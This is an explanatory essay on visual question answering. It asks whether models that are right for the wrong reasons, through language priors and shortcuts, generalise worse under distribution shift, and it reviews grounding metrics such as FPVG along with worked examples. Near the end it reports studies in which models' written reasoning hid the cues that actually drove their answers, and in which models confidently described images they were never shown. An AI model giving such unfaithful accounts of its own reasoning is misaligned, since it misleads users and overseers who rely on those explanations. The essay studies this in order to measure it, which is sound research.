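# Do models that answer visual questions correctly for the wrong reasons generalise worse under distribution shift?

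## What does it mean to answer a visual question correctly for the wrong reason?

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a question about it, such as "How many bikes are there?", and returns a short answer, usually a single word. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gave the task the form that most later work has kept. They collected roughly 760,000 questions about 250,000 images and had ten people answer each question. They wanted the task to be useful for helping people with impaired sight, among other things, and to test understanding, since the questions call for recognising objects, counting, judging a scene and some common sense. But it became clear quite early that answering most of the questions correctly does not show that a system has extracted much from the images.

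### The score and what it rewards

The usual score compares the system's answer with those of the ten people. If n of them gave exactly that answer, the system earns

accuracy = min(n/3, 1)

so three matching people are enough for full marks and one is worth a third. The rule makes room for honest disagreement: "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be right for the same wall. It has costs too. A recent survey, *Visual question answering* (2025), points out that exact matching can mark "dog" wrong where the label is "dogs". The leniency also pays for guessing. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an older survey, reports that a system which answers "yes" to every yes/no question earns 71 per cent on those questions, although "yes" is the majority answer to only 58 per cent of them. Where the ten people split, either answer can earn full marks.

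In 2015 Agrawal and colleagues also tested a network that received only the question, as a control. It scored 50.39 per cent, about seven points below the 57.75 of their best network, which also received the image. People scored 40.81 per cent without the image and 83.30 with it. The network without the image thus did better than people without the image (on a different portion of the test data), presumably because it had learnt the patterns of this particular dataset, while people had only common sense. The researchers' explanation was that a network can exploit regularities in how people ask and answer questions. For example, "What color is the banana?" has a usual answer, which a network can learn without using the image.

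### From lists of answers to general models

The systems behind these numbers were classifiers. The 2015 network turned the whole image into one list of numbers and the question into another, multiplied the two, and picked from the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data. Later models replaced the single list for the image with a set of detected objects. *The Role of Visual Grounding in Visual Question Answering Generalization* (Reich, 2024) describes a typical model that uses the question to weight each object, merges the weighted objects with the question, and outputs a probability for every answer on a fixed list. Much of the research on right and wrong reasons used models of this type, partly because a researcher can delete one object from the input and see whether the answer changes.

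Current systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. They are not limited to a fixed list of answers, and they draw on a great deal of knowledge learned outside the task. These differences affect how far older results apply to them. A classifier from 2018 learned to associate bananas with "yellow" from one training set, and anyone could count how often that set gave "yellow" as the answer. A VLM learns the same association from a vast mixture of text and images, and people outside the company that built it usually cannot make that count.

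### The yellow banana

Suppose 95 of every 100 bananas in the training photographs are yellow. A model could learn to answer "yellow" whenever a question asks for the colour of a banana. On similar new photographs, this rule would be right 95% of the time, so the model would appear to recognise colours well. On photographs of unripe bananas, the same rule would always be wrong.

A cue is any feature of the input that a model can use to choose an answer. In this example, the cue is the wording of the question, but a yellow tablecloth or a price label in the corner of the photograph could also be a cue. A shortcut is a rule that gives correct answers on familiar data by using a cue that does not itself determine the answer. A language prior is the tendency of certain answers to follow certain wordings, whatever the image shows. The survey *Language bias in Visual Question Answering* (2021)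 uses a model that calls a green banana yellow as its classic case. Test data drawn in the same way as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and test data drawn differently are out-of-distribution (OOD). Reich compares a shortcut with memorising the multiplication table, which works perfectly for the numbers in the table. A test confined to those numbers cannot distinguish memorisation from knowing how to multiply.

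The green banana is an outdated example of how models fail at naming colours. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured photographs of everyday objects, such as a strawberry turned blue, and asked three open VLMs what colour "this" object was. All three named the colour in the picture more than 80 per cent of the time, at most about four points less often than with the natural colour, and their typical error was confusing similar hues, such as gold and orange. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, ran the same kind of test on five open models of 3 to 10 billion parameters and found that recolouring lowered their accuracy by at most 7.3 points. One object on a plain background is about the easiest case, so these results leave harder questions open.

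Lietzow and colleagues kept the blue strawberry in view but asked the five models what colour a strawberry *usually* is. Accuracy fell to between 17.7 and 55.7 per cent, because the models tended to give the colour in the picture. For that question, stored knowledge is the right basis for an answer and the picture is misleading. Whether ignoring the image counts as a "wrong reason" therefore depends on what the question asks.

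### Four combinations

For ordinary visual questions, though, the right basis for an answer is in the image, and researchers call it visual grounding when a model bases its answer on the parts of the image relevant to the question. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, split this into two requirements. The image has to influence the answer, and the influence has to come from the relevant part. A model that answers "yellow" from the wording fails the first requirement. A model whose answer about the banana changes when someone edits a ball at the other end of the table fails the second.

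An answer can be correct or incorrect, and grounded or not, which gives four combinations. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) counted how often each occurred when UpDn, a well-known detected-object model, answered in-distribution questions. They used a yes-or-no test called Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG), which checks whether the answer stays the same when the model is given only the relevant objects and changes when it is given only the irrelevant ones.

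| Grounding | Answer | What it looks like with a banana | Share of questions, UpDn, from Reich and Schultz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Correct | The model uses the banana's pixels and answers "green" for a green one | 18.7% |
| Good | Wrong | The model uses the banana's pixels and answers "yellow" for a greenish one | 5.7% |
| Bad | Correct | The model answers "yellow" from the wording, and the banana is yellow | 45.9% |
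| Bad | Wrong | The model answers "yellow" from the wording, and the banana is green | 29.8% |

UpDn answered 64.5 per cent of the questions correctly, but about seven in ten of those correct answers had bad grounding according to FPVG. An answer has to pass both checks to count as well grounded, so some of those answers may have rested on better evidence than the label implies.

A model can give a wrong answer even when its grounding is good. Reich and colleagues mention questions with several acceptable answers of which the dataset lists only one ("man", "boy", "person"), and cases where the model relied on the right object but had a poor description of it. These cases matter for robustness because they show that good reasons do not guarantee accuracy, even before any distribution shift.

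Grounding is also distinct from reasoning, as Reich and Schultz insist. A model asked whether the cup is to the left of the banana might use exactly those two objects and still answer "yes" because "yes" is the more common answer when both are present. It would then be making a bad inference from the right evidence. Grounding is therefore one component of having the right reason. It gets most of the attention because researchers can measure it, at least roughly, by hiding parts of the image.

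### Three ways for the data to change

"Distribution shift" covers changes that have little in common, and a wrong reason does not do the same damage under each of them.

The frequencies of answers can change between training and test sets. The test set might have more green bananas, or more black dogs and fewer white ones, while the photographs otherwise look much the same. Guessing the answer from the question's wording then fails more often, so a model that relies on this language prior should lose accuracy.

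Distribution shift can change how the images look, for example if the test set contains drawings of bananas or pictures from a cheap webcam. If the bananas are still yellow, a model that answers from the wording of the question will be as accurate as before, because it never used the image. A model that bases its answer on the banana in the image may well make more mistakes. Under this kind of shift, the model that answers for the wrong reason may therefore generalise better.

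The agreement between a cue and the correct answer can also change. Suppose half the training photographs show yellow bananas in kitchens and half show green bananas on trees, while half the test photographs show green bananas in kitchens and half show yellow bananas on trees. Yellow and green are as frequent as before, and kitchens and trees look the same, but the setting now predicts the wrong colour every time. Although answer frequencies stay the same in this example, the two kinds of change overlap when the cue is the wording of the question, because changing how often each answer is correct also changes how often the cue predicts the correct answer.

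Work on image classification makes a similar distinction. *OoD-Bench* (2021) distinguishes diversity shift, where the test data have features that the training data lack (or the reverse), from correlation shift, where both have the same features but those features occur with the labels at different rates. *DecAug* (2020) gives examples. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the link between colour and label changes, which is a pure correlation shift. In PACS, the type of picture changes, for instance to cartoons. *DecAug* adds that real data usually involve both kinds of shift. In VQA, *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) sorts nine test sets by whether the change is in the images, the questions, the answers or several of these together, with a separate class for adversarial data. These categories are useful for identifying which part of the data changed, but they do not show which cues stopped working,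 which is the most important information for a question about reasons.

### Where the phrase comes from

In machine learning the phrase goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They worried that a dataset often admits several rules that are about equally accurate but quite different in content. In one experiment they added a small grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square encoded the digit during training but was random in the test. The network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the training images but only 55 per cent in the test, where the same network without the squares had reached 96 per cent. Penalising the network for sensitivity to the region of the square solved the problem. The demonstration is clean because the experimenters planted the cue themselves and then broke its link to the digit, but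 the task is very different from answering open questions about photographs.

The idea became an explicit hypothesis in VQA in 2018, when Agrawal, Batra and colleagues argued in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that a model that answers for the "right reasons", meaning that it grounds its answers in the image, should recognise a black dog even if "white" was the most common answer to such questions in training. They rearranged existing data into a changing-priors split, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test, and deliberately kept the kind of images the same. Accuracy fell sharply for every existing model they tested. Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model at the time, fell from 52.0 per cent on the ordinary split of the second VQA dataset to 25.0 per cent on the rearranged one.

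The collapse in accuracy is good evidence that the models relied on language priors. But it doesn't test the hypothesis about models with good grounding, because the comparison measured only accuracy. Anyone who infers bad reasons from a low score, or better reasons from a higher one, is assuming the link between reasons and robustness that needs testing.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues then grouped many such failures under one name. Their best-known example is a network that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape.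 Shape, location and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) would all have solved the original task, so testing on similar images could not have revealed which one the network used. Geirhos and colleagues also make the often overlooked point that such networks do generalise, but in ways nobody intended. If the features a network relies on are still there after the shift, it still performs well.

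Both general definitions in this history build in the claim that wrong reasons generalise worse, so no experiment could show otherwise. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that do well on familiar data and fail on data that differ. Ross and colleagues call a model right for the right reasons only if its rules "generalize well" and also agree with what experts know. Experiments can test the claim only if we define a shortcut by the cue it uses and leave open how it performs when the data change. Under that definition, the rule "bananas are yellow" is a shortcut whether the test images show ripe bananas, green ones, or drawings in which every banana is yellow.

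### Three claims in one question

With that settled, the question whether models that are right for the wrong reasons generalise worse still runs together three claims.

One is about the answers of a single model. Sort them by the quality of their grounding, and ask whether the badly grounded ones fail more often. For this to be a claim about shift, it is not enough that they fail more often on the new data, because they may have done so on the old data too. The loss has to be larger:

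(error after the shift − error before), for badly grounded answers > (error after the shift − error before), for well-grounded answers

Another approach compares models with each other. It measures how much each model relies on wrong evidence on familiar data, then tests whether the models that rely on it more lose more accuracy on unfamiliar data. Someone choosing between two systems would want to know this, but the measure has to add information that ordinary accuracy doesn't already provide.

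The remaining claim is that training a model to use the right evidence makes it more robust. Such an improvement would be the most useful in practice, provided that it came from the better evidence and not from a side effect of the extra training.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Suppose model A has good grounding on 60 per cent of questions in a shifted test, and is right on 70 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the rest. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58 per cent. Model B has good grounding on only 30 per cent, but it recognises objects better and is right on 90 per cent of those and 50 per cent of the rest, so its accuracy is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62 per cent. Each model is much less accurate on the questions where its grounding is bad. Yet model B, which has more of those questions, is more accurate overall, so ranking the two by grounding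 would put the less accurate model first. The numbers are invented but plausible, since models differ in many ways besides their grounding.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) found something like this split in *VisFIS*, which tested all three relations on models of the older type. Individual predictions were more often correct when the model's explanation matched the regions that people had marked as important, as long as the explanation was also faithful, meaning that it reflected what the model actually used. Across models, the researchers were surprised to find that their measures of right reasoning predicted accuracy on shifted data no better than accuracy on familiar data alone did. Training with the human markings raised accuracy on shifted data, by up to 4.7 points over earlier methods and unsupervised baselines on one dataset. Shrestha and colleagues had shown that earlier methods of this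 kind improved accuracy just as much when the marked regions were random, but when Ying and colleagues ran the same check, random regions did not produce their improvement.

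## How can one tell what a correct answer rests on?

All three claims depend on knowing what an answer rests on, and researchers can't tell this from the answer alone. They therefore look inside the model for signs of what influenced the answer, or change the input and see whether the answer changes. They can also ask current models what their answers rest on. Each of these methods can mislead, and different methods can give very different results for the same model.

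An explanation of a model's answer is plausible if it matches what a person would consider relevant, and faithful if it shows what the model actually used. Suppose a model correctly answers that a banana is yellow, and a heat map marks the banana as the important part of the photograph. The map is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model took "yellow" from the question's wording. A map that marks the tablecloth is implausible, but it may be faithful if the model used the tablecloth. An explanation is evidence that the model had a good reason for its answer only if it is both plausible and faithful.

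Checking plausibility only requires a record of what people find relevant. For the VQA-HAT dataset, people used a mouse to sharpen the parts of a blurred image they needed. GQA, a large set of generated questions about real photographs, includes automatic pointers to the objects each question concerns. Ying and colleagues score plausibility as the rank correlation between such relevance ratings and the model's importance scores for the same objects. Faithfulness is much harder to check, because nobody has a list of what the model used.

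### Attention, gradients and leaving objects out

The easiest importance scores to obtain are the ones a model already produces. In UpDn these are the attention weights of the detected objects, and one can add up the weights of the relevant ones. This assumes that an object with a high weight also had a large influence on the answer, which Reich and colleagues note has long been disputed. UpDn is a simple case because it has a single attention step. Transformers, the networks behind current models, have many layers of attention, and it isn't obvious which weights to use.

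Gradient methods, such as the popular Grad-CAM, measure how quickly the score of the chosen answer would change if the numbers describing an object changed slightly. They rely on the assumption that the effect of a small change indicates how much the answer depends on the whole object, which may not be true. If the score for "yellow" is already near its maximum, small changes to the banana can leave it almost unchanged, even though removing the banana would change the answer.

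Leaving one object out tests that directly. If f is the score of the model's answer, then

importance of object j = f(all objects) − f(all objects except j)

Deleting one object at a time takes one run per object, and the results are misleading when objects can stand in for each other. Object detectors often draw several overlapping boxes around the same thing. In Reich and colleagues' GQA experiments, an image had 91 boxes on average, of which five counted as relevant to the question. If one box around a banana is deleted, the model may still have four others, so each box can look unimportant even though the answer depends on the banana. Keeping only one object at a time avoids this problem but misses evidence that requires several objects together, such as the cup and the banana in "Is the cup to the left of the banana?"

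### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers can test an importance ranking by removing whole groups of objects. Let p(all) be the probability that the model gives to its own answer when it has every object, p(kept) the probability of that same answer when it has only the supposedly important objects, and p(rest) the probability when it has only the others. Then

sufficiency = p(all) − p(kept)

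comprehensiveness = p(all) − p(rest)

A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name. If a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90 from the whole image, 0.88 from the banana alone and 0.30 from the image without the banana, sufficiency is 0.02 and comprehensiveness is 0.60. The banana alone is enough to support the answer, and removing it greatly lowers the model's confidence.

Ying and colleagues used the two scores to compare methods of ranking objects. For UpDn on a subset of GQA, keeping only the objects with the highest attention weights lowered confidence by 0.1 percentage points on average, while removing them lowered it by 11.3. With a plain gradient ranking, keeping only the top objects lowered confidence by 14.8 points and removing them lowered it by 1.6. The gradients were evidently a poor guide to what this model used. Ranking objects by leaving out one at a time worked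 about as well as attention. Gradients did better on artificial images of simple shapes, but still worse than attention.

But a removed object has to be replaced with something. Ying and colleagues replaced the object's description with a row of −1s, which doesn't appear in normal training. To show how much this mattered, they also trained a version of UpDn with random objects blanked out. On the artificial images the two versions were almost equally accurate (71.4 and 71.7 per cent). Yet when only the top-ranked objects were kept, the normal version's confidence fell by 34.7 points, while that of the version trained with blanks rose by 5.3. Part of that difference may reflect a real change in what the model uses, but a good part is probably due to the unfamiliar input. For this reason, they used models trained with blanks to compare ranking methods.

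If the annotations decide which objects to keep, the same formulas test the model instead of the ranking. Reich and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this use. First, researchers usually average the two scores separately, and a model that ignores the image gets perfect sufficiency because removing objects doesn't affect its answer. Many of UpDn's answers had excellent sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness. Second, the scores track only one answer's probability. If removing objects lowers the probability of "yellow" from 0.41 to 0.405 and raises that of "green" from 0.40 to 0.50, sufficiency is an excellent 0.005 even though the model has changed its answer.

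### Three "right for the right reasons" scores

Ying and colleagues also defined three scores for whole models, using the objects that human annotations mark as important.

- **Sufficiency** is the model's accuracy when it has only the important objects.
- **Uncertainty** is the average probability of the model's favourite answer when it has only unimportant objects. Lower is better, because a model without evidence should not be confident.
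- **Invariance** is how often the answer given from the important objects alone stays the same when random selections of unimportant objects join them. The score averages three such selections per question.

Sufficiency here is an accuracy, so it should be high, unlike the sufficiency defined above, which is a difference. The table gives the scores of three versions of UpDn on the artificial images. VisFIS, the researchers' own training method, rewards all these properties together.

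| Training of UpDn | Sufficiency (high is good) | Uncertainty (low is good) | Invariance (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 48.8 | 55.2 | 77.9 |
| Rewarded only for uncertainty without evidence | 10.8 | 4.2 | 86.6 |
| VisFIS | 76.7 | 43.6 | 91.7 |

The version in the middle row has a nearly ideal uncertainty score and beats the normal version on invariance. But when shown exactly the objects it needs, it answers only about one question in nine correctly. It seems to have learnt to give uncertain answers whenever something is missing. A model that never used the image would score 100 per cent on invariance, so the scores are informative only when read together. The ideal behind the uncertainty score is also debatable, because a sensible person asked about the colour of a banana that isn't in view would still guess yellow.

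### FPVG, step by step

FPVG, the yes-or-no test behind the four combinations in the previous section, avoids both weaknesses that Reich and colleagues found. It tests the two requirements on the same question and uses actual answers instead of probabilities.

The procedure first sorts the detected boxes. A box is relevant if the area it shares with an annotated relevant object is more than half of the area the two cover together. A box is irrelevant only if it covers no more than a quarter of any annotated relevant object. Boxes in between belong to neither group, so that parts of a relevant object aren't counted as irrelevant.

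The model then answers the question three times, with all the boxes, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. The answer counts as well grounded if

answer(all) = answer(relevant) and answer(all) ≠ answer(irrelevant)

A model's FPVG score is the percentage of questions that pass. Whether the answer is correct plays no part in it.

A photograph shows a green banana next to a yellow ball on a white table, and the question is "What colour is the banana?" The model answers "green" when given all the boxes and when given only the banana's box, but "yellow" when given only the boxes for the ball and the table. The answer passes because it stays the same when everything irrelevant is removed and changes when the banana is removed.

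Suppose instead that the banana is yellow and the model works in the same way. It answers "yellow" both with all the boxes and with only the banana. Without the banana it gives its default guess, which is also "yellow", so the answer fails FPVG's test even though the model used the banana just as before. FPVG therefore labels an answer as badly grounded whenever the evidence and the model's default guess agree. This must happen often with yes/no questions.

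The run with only irrelevant objects is meant to catch models that ignore the image, and it lowers scores sharply. On the familiar part of a smaller GQA set, UpDn kept its answer on 77.6 per cent of questions when it had only the relevant objects, but only 17.5 per cent passed the full test. On the other 60 per cent, it also kept its answer when it had only the irrelevant objects. In some of these cases the model ignored the image, and in others its answer merely matched its default guess. FPVG cannot distinguish the two. When Reich and colleagues left this run out, the ranking of models changed and their result for shifted data reversed. They took this as a reason to keep the run, because the new ranking conflicted with what the models' designs suggested. That is reasonable, but it means they used expectations about the models to choose how to test them.

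### What FPVG found on GQA

In 2023 Reich and colleagues applied the test to a range of models on GQA, including OSCAR+, MCAN and VLR. OSCAR+ is a transformer pretrained on large collections of images and text, then trained on GQA. MCAN is a transformer without that pretraining. VLR is a symbolic system that turns the image into a list of objects and relations, turns the question into a small program, and runs the program on the list to get the answer. Its designers prioritised grounding over accuracy.

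| Model | Object detector | Accuracy | Well grounded (FPVG) | Accuracy with only irrelevant objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | Detectron2 | 55.5% | 25.4% | 44.3% |
| MCAN | Detectron2 | 66.2% | 26.4% | 44.6% |
| OSCAR+ | VinVL | 70.5% | 26.4% | 50.2% |
| UpDn trained with VisFIS | Detectron2 | 57.1% | 32.6% | 43.3% |
| VLR | Detectron2 | 57.3% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| UpDn | VinVL | 65.2% | 33.2% | 43.0% |

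OSCAR+ was the most accurate model, at about 70 per cent, but only 26.4 per cent of its answers were well grounded, compared with 36.2 per cent for VLR, which was 13 points less accurate. The two used different object detectors, though, which can affect FPVG scores. UpDn's score rose by almost eight points with the detector that OSCAR+ used, and Reich and colleagues warn against comparing scores across detectors. MCAN and VLR are a fairer comparison because they shared a detector. MCAN was nine points more accurate, but its share of well-grounded answers was ten points lower. OSCAR+ was also less well grounded than UpDn, an older and simpler model, when both used the same detector.

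The last column helps explain the low scores. OSCAR+ still answered half the questions correctly with all the relevant evidence removed, and every answer that is correct both with and without that evidence fails FPVG.

### Do the methods agree?

Reich and colleagues checked FPVG against attention, Grad-CAM and leaving one object out, using the UpDn model on the same questions. For a question with three relevant objects, for example, they counted how many of these were among the three objects that each method ranked highest.

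| Ranking method | Relevant objects ranked at the top, well-grounded questions | The same, badly grounded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 60.9% | 26.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 10.4% | 8.5% |
| Leaving one object out | 29.8% | 16.0% |

All three methods put more of the relevant objects at the top of their rankings for questions that passed FPVG, which is some support for the test. But the difference with Grad-CAM is only two points, and leaving one object out isn't a fully independent check because, like FPVG, it works by deletion.

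More importantly, the rows differ widely. For the same answers by the same model, attention put about six in ten relevant objects at the top, while Grad-CAM put one in ten there. Someone who judged UpDn by its attention would call its well-grounded answers reasonably focused, but someone who used Grad-CAM would conclude that it hardly used the relevant objects. A claim that a model "looks at the right place" therefore means little unless it names the method and includes some check of that method's faithfulness.

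Besides the default guess, FPVG is limited by its reliance on annotations to define which objects are relevant, since these can be incomplete. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a footballer's shirt, where the annotation marks one player but his teammates are also in the picture. When that player is removed, the model can still get the colour from the others' shirts. Its answer then stays correct without the "relevant" object and fails the test, even though it rests on good evidence.

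The method also excludes any question for which the detector finds no relevant object, which left about 114,000 of the 132,000 GQA questions with one detector and 110,000 with the other. The reduced inputs are unnatural as well. A model trained on images with dozens of boxes may change its answer because it now receives only five, not because it had relied on the missing ones. Finally, the method needs an input made of separable objects, but current VLMs usually receive the image as a grid of patches. A researcher would have to black out or repaint regions instead, which makes the images unnatural in new ways.

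### Taking the whole image away

Withholding the image is much simpler and works with any model. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's accuracy without the image by its accuracy with it. On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. Some of that is luck. One of the benchmarks, on radiology, had only yes/no questions, and blind guessing gets about half of those right.

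The result also depends on how one withholds the image. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out. Without that warning, it tended to answer as though it had an image. The usual practice of asking a model to guess may therefore underestimate how much it can answer from text.

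A correct answer without the image proves that the question didn't require the image, but the model may still have used the image when it had one. The visual evidence and the model's guess may lead to the same answer, which is also why the yellow banana fails FPVG. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, also say that nobody can tell from the output alone whether an answer relied on the image. As a stand-in, they labelled an answer as suspect if the model gave the same answer, in very similar words, with and without the image. They then trained simple classifiers to recover this label from the internal activity of two open models while the image was present. On matched pairs, where guessing would score 50 per cent, a linear classifier reached 72 per cent for one model and 61 per cent for the other.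 The label therefore corresponds to something inside the models, but because the classifiers were trained on it, their success can't confirm that it identifies the answers the models gave without using the image.

### Changing one cue

If the suspicion is about a particular cue, a researcher can leave the relevant evidence alone and change only the cue. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with questions such as which of two outlined objects is closer to the camera. They made two versions of each question. In one the cue pointed to the right answer, and in the other it pointed to the wrong one. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around an option, and others were in the image, such as a thicker outline around one object. The measure is

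accuracy gap = accuracy when the cue helps − accuracy when it misleads

Suppose a model answers two versions of each question, one with a helpful cue and one with a misleading cue. McNemar's test checks whether the difference in accuracy between the versions could be due to chance. It uses only the pairs on which the model got one version right and the other wrong. If *a* is the number of pairs it got right only with the helpful cue, and *b* the number it got right only with the misleading one, the test statistic is (*a* − *b*)²/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 20 and *b* = 5, this is 225/25 = 9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

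An edited test needs a matched control because an edit rarely changes only one thing. Suppose someone cuts bananas out of kitchen photographs and pastes them into gardens, and a model's error rate rises from 20 to 30 per cent. The rise could come partly from the model's reliance on the kitchen and partly from the ragged edges and odd lighting that pasting leaves. A matched control would paste the same bananas into other kitchens with the same tool. If the error rate there is 26 per cent, the misleading setting accounts for only four of the ten extra points. The model's reliance on a cue is its error rate when the cue misleads minus its error rate in the matched control.

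Balasubramanian and colleagues' pairs have a built-in control, since both versions contain a hint, which points to the right answer in one and a wrong answer in the other. But the gap in accuracy between the versions combines the help from right hints with the harm from wrong ones. A model that scores 80 per cent with right hints and 60 per cent with wrong ones has a gap of 20 points, but if it scores 70 per cent without hints, the wrong ones lower its score by only 10 points. For some cues, the researchers couldn't make pairs and had to compare different images, such as water birds photographed on water and on land. One group may then be harder for reasons unrelated to the background. Cue edits are still the most direct evidence available about a specific wrong reason, but they can only test cues that somebody has thought of.

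### Asking further questions

The remaining methods use the model's own words. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) tests the perception behind an answer with a simpler question. For example, a model that says a banana is ripe enough to eat is also asked whether the banana is mostly green or yellow. The researchers collected 238,000 such sub-questions. To check that these were enough to answer the main questions, they gave people the sub-questions and their answers but no image. People answered 89.3 per cent of the main questions correctly this way, compared with 52 per cent without the sub-questions or the image.

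The researchers then tested Pythia, a leading model of 2018. It got both questions right in 50.1 per cent of cases, only the main question in 19.7 per cent, only the sub-question in 17.4 and neither in 12.8. When it got the main question right, it got the sub-question wrong 28.3 per cent of the time (19.7 out of 69.8).

A failed sub-question suggests that the model reached its correct main answer for the wrong reasons, but doesn't prove it. The model may have judged ripeness from black spots, or it may register the colour without connecting it to the word "yellow". Two correct answers don't prove much either, since the model can reach each by a separate shortcut. The study's attempt to improve Pythia gives a hint of this. Further training on sub-questions raised the share of correct main answers with a correct sub-answer from 71.7 to 76.2 per cent, but on a version of the sub-questions balanced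 against guessing, the share fell from 75.7 to 74.6 per cent.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

A current VLM can write out its reasoning before it answers, often with a description of what is in the image. This text is also model output, and it can be plausible without accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer.

A model can produce detailed visual reasoning without an image. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about images they had not been given. On average, the models confidently described visual details in more than 60 per cent of cases, including number plates and medical findings, and the descriptions read like those of real images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored the leading multimodal models and, on average, radiologists, and its explanations were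 sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested written reasoning with the image present. When a cue had changed a model's answer, they had another model, GPT-4.1, judge whether the reasoning mentioned using the cue. It almost never did in models without special training in reasoning or in models trained to imitate written examples of reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, mentioned using explicit text hints fairly often, but hints placed in the image less often. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of an outline or the left-right position of the objects. In a test on portraits, no model mentioned using a person's gender to judge hair colour, although many mentioned gender in passing.

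The main test used only 100 base questions and models from 2025 or earlier, and for one of the commercial models the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning. Newer models may mention more of the cues that influence them. Still, the results suggest that visual shortcuts are hard to detect by reading the reasoning, because the models tended not to mention the subtle visual cues. Sometimes a model reasoned its way to the correct answer and then abruptly gave the one that the cue suggested. Balasubramanian and colleagues propose such reversals as a warning sign, but they found them less often with cues in the image than with cues in the text.

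## When should a wrong reason cost accuracy after a shift?

The accuracy a model loses after a shift depends on both how much it relies on a cue and how often that cue leads to wrong answers in the new data. A model that always answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana has a bad reason, but it loses no accuracy in a shop that sells only yellow bananas.

### Error and the share of misleading questions

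Call a question misleading if the cue suggests a wrong answer to it, whether or not the model follows the cue. Let d be the proportion of misleading questions in a test, e₁ the model's error rate on them, and e₀ its error rate on the rest. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, use this relation, for a single cue, to choose between VLMs:

expected error = (1 − d) × e₀ + d × e₁ = e₀ + d × (e₁ − e₀)

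For a single test, this is just a weighted average. It becomes a prediction only if we assume that e₀ and e₁ stay fixed when d changes. The misleading questions in the new data must be no harder, on average, than those in the old data, and the same must hold for the other questions. Error is then a straight line in d that starts at e₀ and has slope e₁ − e₀. Reliance, measured with edited images and matched controls, is meant to estimate that slope.

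In an invented example, model A errs on 5 per cent of ordinary questions and 45 per cent of misleading ones, while model B errs on 12 and 20 per cent.

| Misleading questions in the test | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| 22% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 20.0% |

The lines cross where 5 + 40d = 12 + 8d, which gives d = 7/32, or about 22 per cent. A is the better model below that point, even though it answers for the wrong reasons, and B is better above it.

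"Generalises worse" can mean losing more accuracy in the shift or being less accurate after it. If misleading questions go from 2 to 15 per cent of the data, A's error rises from 5.8 to 11.0 per cent and B's from 12.2 to 13.2. A's wrong reason makes it lose five times as much accuracy as B, but A is still more accurate and so the better choice for the new data. If the cue instead misleads less often than before, A gains more than B.

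Two straight lines cross at most once, and these don't cross at all if one model is better on both kinds of question. If they do cross, the models' ranking reverses, so any score that gives each model a single number must rank them wrongly on one side of the crossing. Mohammad and Younis make this point about leaderboards, and it also applies to a grounding score, even a perfect one.

They also give a real case from Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. In the shifted test, the background was always misleading and text in the image was misleading half the time. Their measurements implied that each unit of this shift would add 31 points of error to one open VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 4 points to another, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Qwen had the lower predicted error without the shift, but in the shifted test it got 53.8 per cent of questions wrong, compared with 48.8 per cent for LLaVA.

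With several cues, the simplest extension adds one term for each, but this is only roughly right. When Mohammad and Younis combined cues on Waterbirds, the total loss in accuracy was more than 10 points smaller than the sum of the separate losses in 36 per cent of cases, presumably because a cue can't make an answer wrong if another cue has already done so.

### When the pictures change but the cue does not

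The assumption that error rates stay fixed fails in the webcam case from the first section, where the images get worse and bananas are as yellow as ever. Write r for e₁ − e₀, and mark values after the shift with a dash. The change in error then has three parts:

change in error = (e₀′ − e₀) + (d′ − d) × r + d′ × (r′ − r)

The first part of the accuracy loss comes from the new data being harder in general, the second from the cue misleading more often, and the third from a change in how much the model relies on the cue. People who warn about shortcuts usually mean only the second part.

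In another invented example with models A and B, the shift blurs the pictures, and 5 per cent of questions are misleading both before and after it. A answers mostly from the wording, so its error on ordinary questions rises only from 5 to 7 per cent. B needs to see the banana, so its error on those questions rises from 12 to 30 per cent. If reliance doesn't change, A loses 2 points of accuracy and B loses 18. A has the worse reasons but generalises better by either measure.

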